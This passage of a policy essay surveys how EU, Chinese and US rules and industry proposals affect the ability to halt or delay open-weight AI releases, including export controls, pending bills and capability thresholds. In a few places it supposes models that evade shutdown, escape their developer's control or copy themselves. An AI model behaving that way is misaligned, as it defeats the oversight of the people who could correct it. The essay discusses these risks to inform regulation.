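Some open models had already passed the threshold by August 2025, according to *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. The commentary calls such thresholds arbitrary and warns that developers above them face uncertain liability.

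The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers who release models, but it doesn't require them to wait or get approval before publishing. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses. Such an order would amount to a halt within the EU for a hosted model, but if the weights had already been published, it would affect only the European hosts that obeyed.

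### China

China could do more than any other country to lengthen the window, since its companies publish most of the strongest open models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can stop these releases, by law or by other means, and so must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world and showed that China was less far behind than many had thought. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves.

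Webster thought cyber threats to Chinese interests might eventually change the government's mind. GLM-5.3 evidently did not change it, since Z.ai published the model's weights 11 days after the article appeared.

On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models with restricted technology, but not foreign customers' use of a model through an interface. This is a sensible distinction for anyone who wants to keep a halt possible. But the draft is lenient toward open models, since it would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt technology that is already public.

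According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China would ban outright exports of the core technology behind large models trained on key sensitive state data and behind agents that serve national defense or core government work.

The draft goes further than the EU's duties because a licensing rule can delay a release and a prohibition can stop one. But it selects models by the technology and data inside them rather than by what they can do. A model that had learned to evade shutdown from ordinary data might get its simplified license within days. The controls aren't final, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). This at least gives officials notice before the files leave.

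Chinese officials have considered stricter rules. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June, with options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes a possible policy of "selective openness", under which good-enough models would stay open while Beijing restricted the best. It would matter for a halt whether only the developer or many Chinese companies held the restricted models' weights, since a single leak would make them public.

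### The United States

The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of AI models that cannot delay any developer, though the US government also has an emergency power that can. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the review covers. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

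Thirty days is almost three times as long as outsiders had with Kimi K3 before its weights came out. But Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the order as ruling out any mandatory license for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models, and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* finds no penalty for a developer that opts out. The framework also exempted open-weight models, though Mitchell (2026) reported in August, in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, that officials were considering including them.

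The emergency power is export control. On 12 June, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone after the Commerce Department ordered that foreign nationals be denied access. The government feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks later the government let "certain trusted partners" have Mythos 5. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. DW adds that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. So in practice the government was already staging the release of closed models.

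A similar order could keep an American developer from publishing weights, because foreign nationals can download public weights too. The order would have to be issued before publication, and it would not bind developers in China. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, Zhipu (Z.ai) launched GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic's models went offline, cited the order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American AI, and saw its shares rise 33%.

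California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and tell the state about critical incidents. They must also address catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, but the law doesn't give any official the power to postpone a release. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety protocols and incident reports.

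Three bills under consideration in Congress in early December would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external deployment |
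| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, but earlier drafts would have. A House proposal in June would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate proposal that would also have overridden them.

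The SAFE AI Act would do the most for an emergency halt. By testing models before companies use them internally, evaluators could learn of a capability close to the day its window opens, instead of months later. The commerce secretary could also issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law. Most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the length of tasks that the best models can handle would by then have grown by a factor of

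2^(18/3.6) = 2^5 = 32

The White House's task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors can warn about a release, but hiring them does not by itself delay it.

### What the developers and their critics want

Kimi K3's strength and low price set off a public dispute over open weights in July 2026. Reports that US officials might ban American businesses from using Chinese open models prompted Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 organizations eventually signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. It also concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard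 to trace or reverse.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denied ever seeking a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would also not lengthen the period in which a halt is possible, because the weights would still be public.

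Amodei wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The statement doesn't specify what should follow a bad result, so it is unclear whether the tests could delay a release or only produce a report. Amodei adds that the tests would have to be global and include China to work, and thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China as well.

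Without an agreement, Amodei would slow foreign developers by keeping advanced chips from China and cracking down on large-scale distillation. Both measures could delay a rival's comparable release (R in the minimum rule) without regulating open weights. But their effect would be uncertain and hard to time, so a government could not plan a halt around them.

AI Frontiers argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that a government should restrict one only when it has confident evidence of a risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means. The commentary described the advantage that the best models gave attackers as negligible, which was plausible when it appeared in August 2025. After GLM-5.3 and the attacks of autumn 2026, that description is no longer plausible, at least for hacking. Requiring evidence before restricting a model also works badly when its release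 can't be reversed, because the evidence may arrive only after publication.

The two sides agree more about testing than about what should happen afterward. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement that developers get outside evaluations before release, share them with CAISI or AISI, and document why they decided to publish. A law that also let an evaluator postpone release while a serious question remained unresolved would leave some time for a halt without banning open models as a class.

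Leading AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (Gupta, Fuller and Speer, 2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes granting it to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

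This rule combines a release schedule with an evaluation that models must pass, and it could either help or hinder a halt. Companies that can lawfully cooperate on safety might find it easier to agree to stop a dangerous model. But a company with a legal duty to publish has less freedom to withhold weights than one that made a voluntary promise, as xAI did for Grok 3. The contract would need a stop clause that applied even to models that had already passed their evaluation.

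### Objections to a binding rule

Many opponents of restrictions worry most about concentration of power. The July letter argues that open weights spread the gains of AI instead of leaving them in a few hands. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a few companies. Regulation can also concentrate power. In June, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, and The Decoder pointed out that this would favor large, well-funded companies and could severely restrict Chinese open models.

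A short delay would change little here, because open models already trail closed ones by several months. A permanent ceiling would change much more if the closed models above it kept improving. A law could reduce this effect by requiring companies with models above the ceiling to sell hosted access on equal terms, although customers would still depend on those companies. Open weights also can't prevent the concentration of power that Amodei fears most, in which an authoritarian government secretly trains a superior model for its army and police.

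Whoever can halt a model can take it away from people who rely on it. The June order was meant to exclude foreign nationals but cut off every user in the world, for 19 days in the case of Fable 5. Keeping emergency halts possible means accepting that someone will hold this kind of power. A good law would specify who may use it, on what evidence and for how long, and would let the company and its customers appeal.

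The letter also describes closed models as single points of failure, because outsiders can break into them and they can go wrong in ways that only their developers can see. This is a good reason for a hospital or a ministry not to depend on one provider, but a weaker reason to publish weights. Several competing providers, or several licensed hosts for one model, would also offer a fallback, and each could still obey a halt order. The fallback would fail in one case, if a halt covered all the models at once. A country might therefore want essential services to be able to run on older open models whose risks evaluators know well.

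Outside scrutiny is harder to replace. Researchers who have the weights can look for hidden behavior that a hosted interface doesn't reveal, and according to the letter, many independent teams are likely to find more flaws than one company's staff. A government could give selected researchers access to the weights in a sandbox, as *Beyond the Binary* proposes, or place evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would. Either would involve far fewer people than a public release, and somebody would have to choose them, but their findings could still lead to a halt. If a researcher discovers after the weights are published that a model can copy itself, people can use the discovery to defend themselves but can no longer withdraw the model.

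The evidence is mixed on whether restrictions slow defenders. About 100 cybersecurity leaders protested in June that the order against Anthropic had taken the best models away from defenders. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) adds that lawful users need open models for authorized security testing and for sensitive data, and that limits won't stop sophisticated attackers from finding other routes. Commey's model gives some support to this argument when defenders find substitutes more slowly than attackers do.

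Amodei doubts that wide access generally favors defenders. With a sufficiently capable model, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. Defenders may well fare better against hacking, since they can sometimes repair a flaw within hours. A binding rule could therefore allow developers to publish models whose main danger is hacking earlier than models that could help cause pandemics. Models that might evade shutdown would need a separate test, because no defender yet has a proven way to find every copy.

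Finally, American restrictions could leave open-weight development to Chinese companies. Gupta and colleagues say that Chinese models have already become the global default for developers who want open weights, partly because American companies release theirs irregularly. A strict rule that applied only in the United States would make this worse, and it would hardly lengthen the window, because Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. This is a good objection to the United States acting alone, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers both countries, or to an American rule that lets companies publish freely below a capability ceiling, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

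### Limits on the frontier itself

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed limiting capability as well as release. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would agree on a series of thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to Constantin's summary of the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind, and they point to the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's September pause. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

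Their yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

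A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Anyone with an open model's weights can calculate its perplexity, so releases from abroad would be easy to check. But perplexity could miss abilities that come from later training. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, so a limit on the base model's perplexity would have treated the two alike, even though only GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated exploits in Anthropic's tests.

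A limit on closed models alone would also use up the lead that makes a halt possible. Suppose companies agree to stop at models that can handle 32-hour tasks and to review the limit after six months. The best open model can handle 16-hour tasks, and its developers keep doubling that length every 3.6 months. They reach 32 hours after 3.6 months. By the review, they have reached

16 × 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 51 hours

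Once the open models catch up, the closed ones have no capability on this measure that the open ones lack. Shutting down every closed model would then remove only capabilities that people could still get by downloading an open model. For the remaining 2.4 months, new capabilities would appear first in open models, and their windows would be zero unless the developers delayed releasing the weights.

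Open developers might slow down before then, because they learn from the methods and outputs of closed models and would have less to copy if the frontier stopped advancing. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. But even if Chinese developers only caught up, the United States would lose its lead.

To preserve it, the agreement would also have to limit open releases, and at a lower level. In this example, it might let companies run models on their own servers that can handle 32-hour tasks on their own, but forbid anyone to publish the weights of models that can handle tasks longer than 8 hours. Since a 16-hour model is already public, evaluators would have to either exempt it and apply the rule only to later releases, or raise the release limit to 16 hours and leave a gap of one doubling. Both limits would then stay fixed until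 a review. If the frontier limit rose to 64 hours, the release limit would not have to rise with it. Evaluators could first check whether the models between the two limits had done anything that called for a halt.

OpenAI's criterion supports a stricter capability limit for models with published weights. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and nobody can monitor every copy of a published model. A capability that passes their test in a hosted model could therefore fail it in a downloadable one.

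Such an agreement would be hard for the companies that signed the July letter, including OpenAI, to accept because it would restrict open models before they had caused harm. It would also strengthen the concentration objection, because during a long hold a few companies could sell access to models far above the release limit while everyone else waited for the next review. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities at American companies, but open developers in China would remain free to catch up unless Beijing adopted a matching limit.
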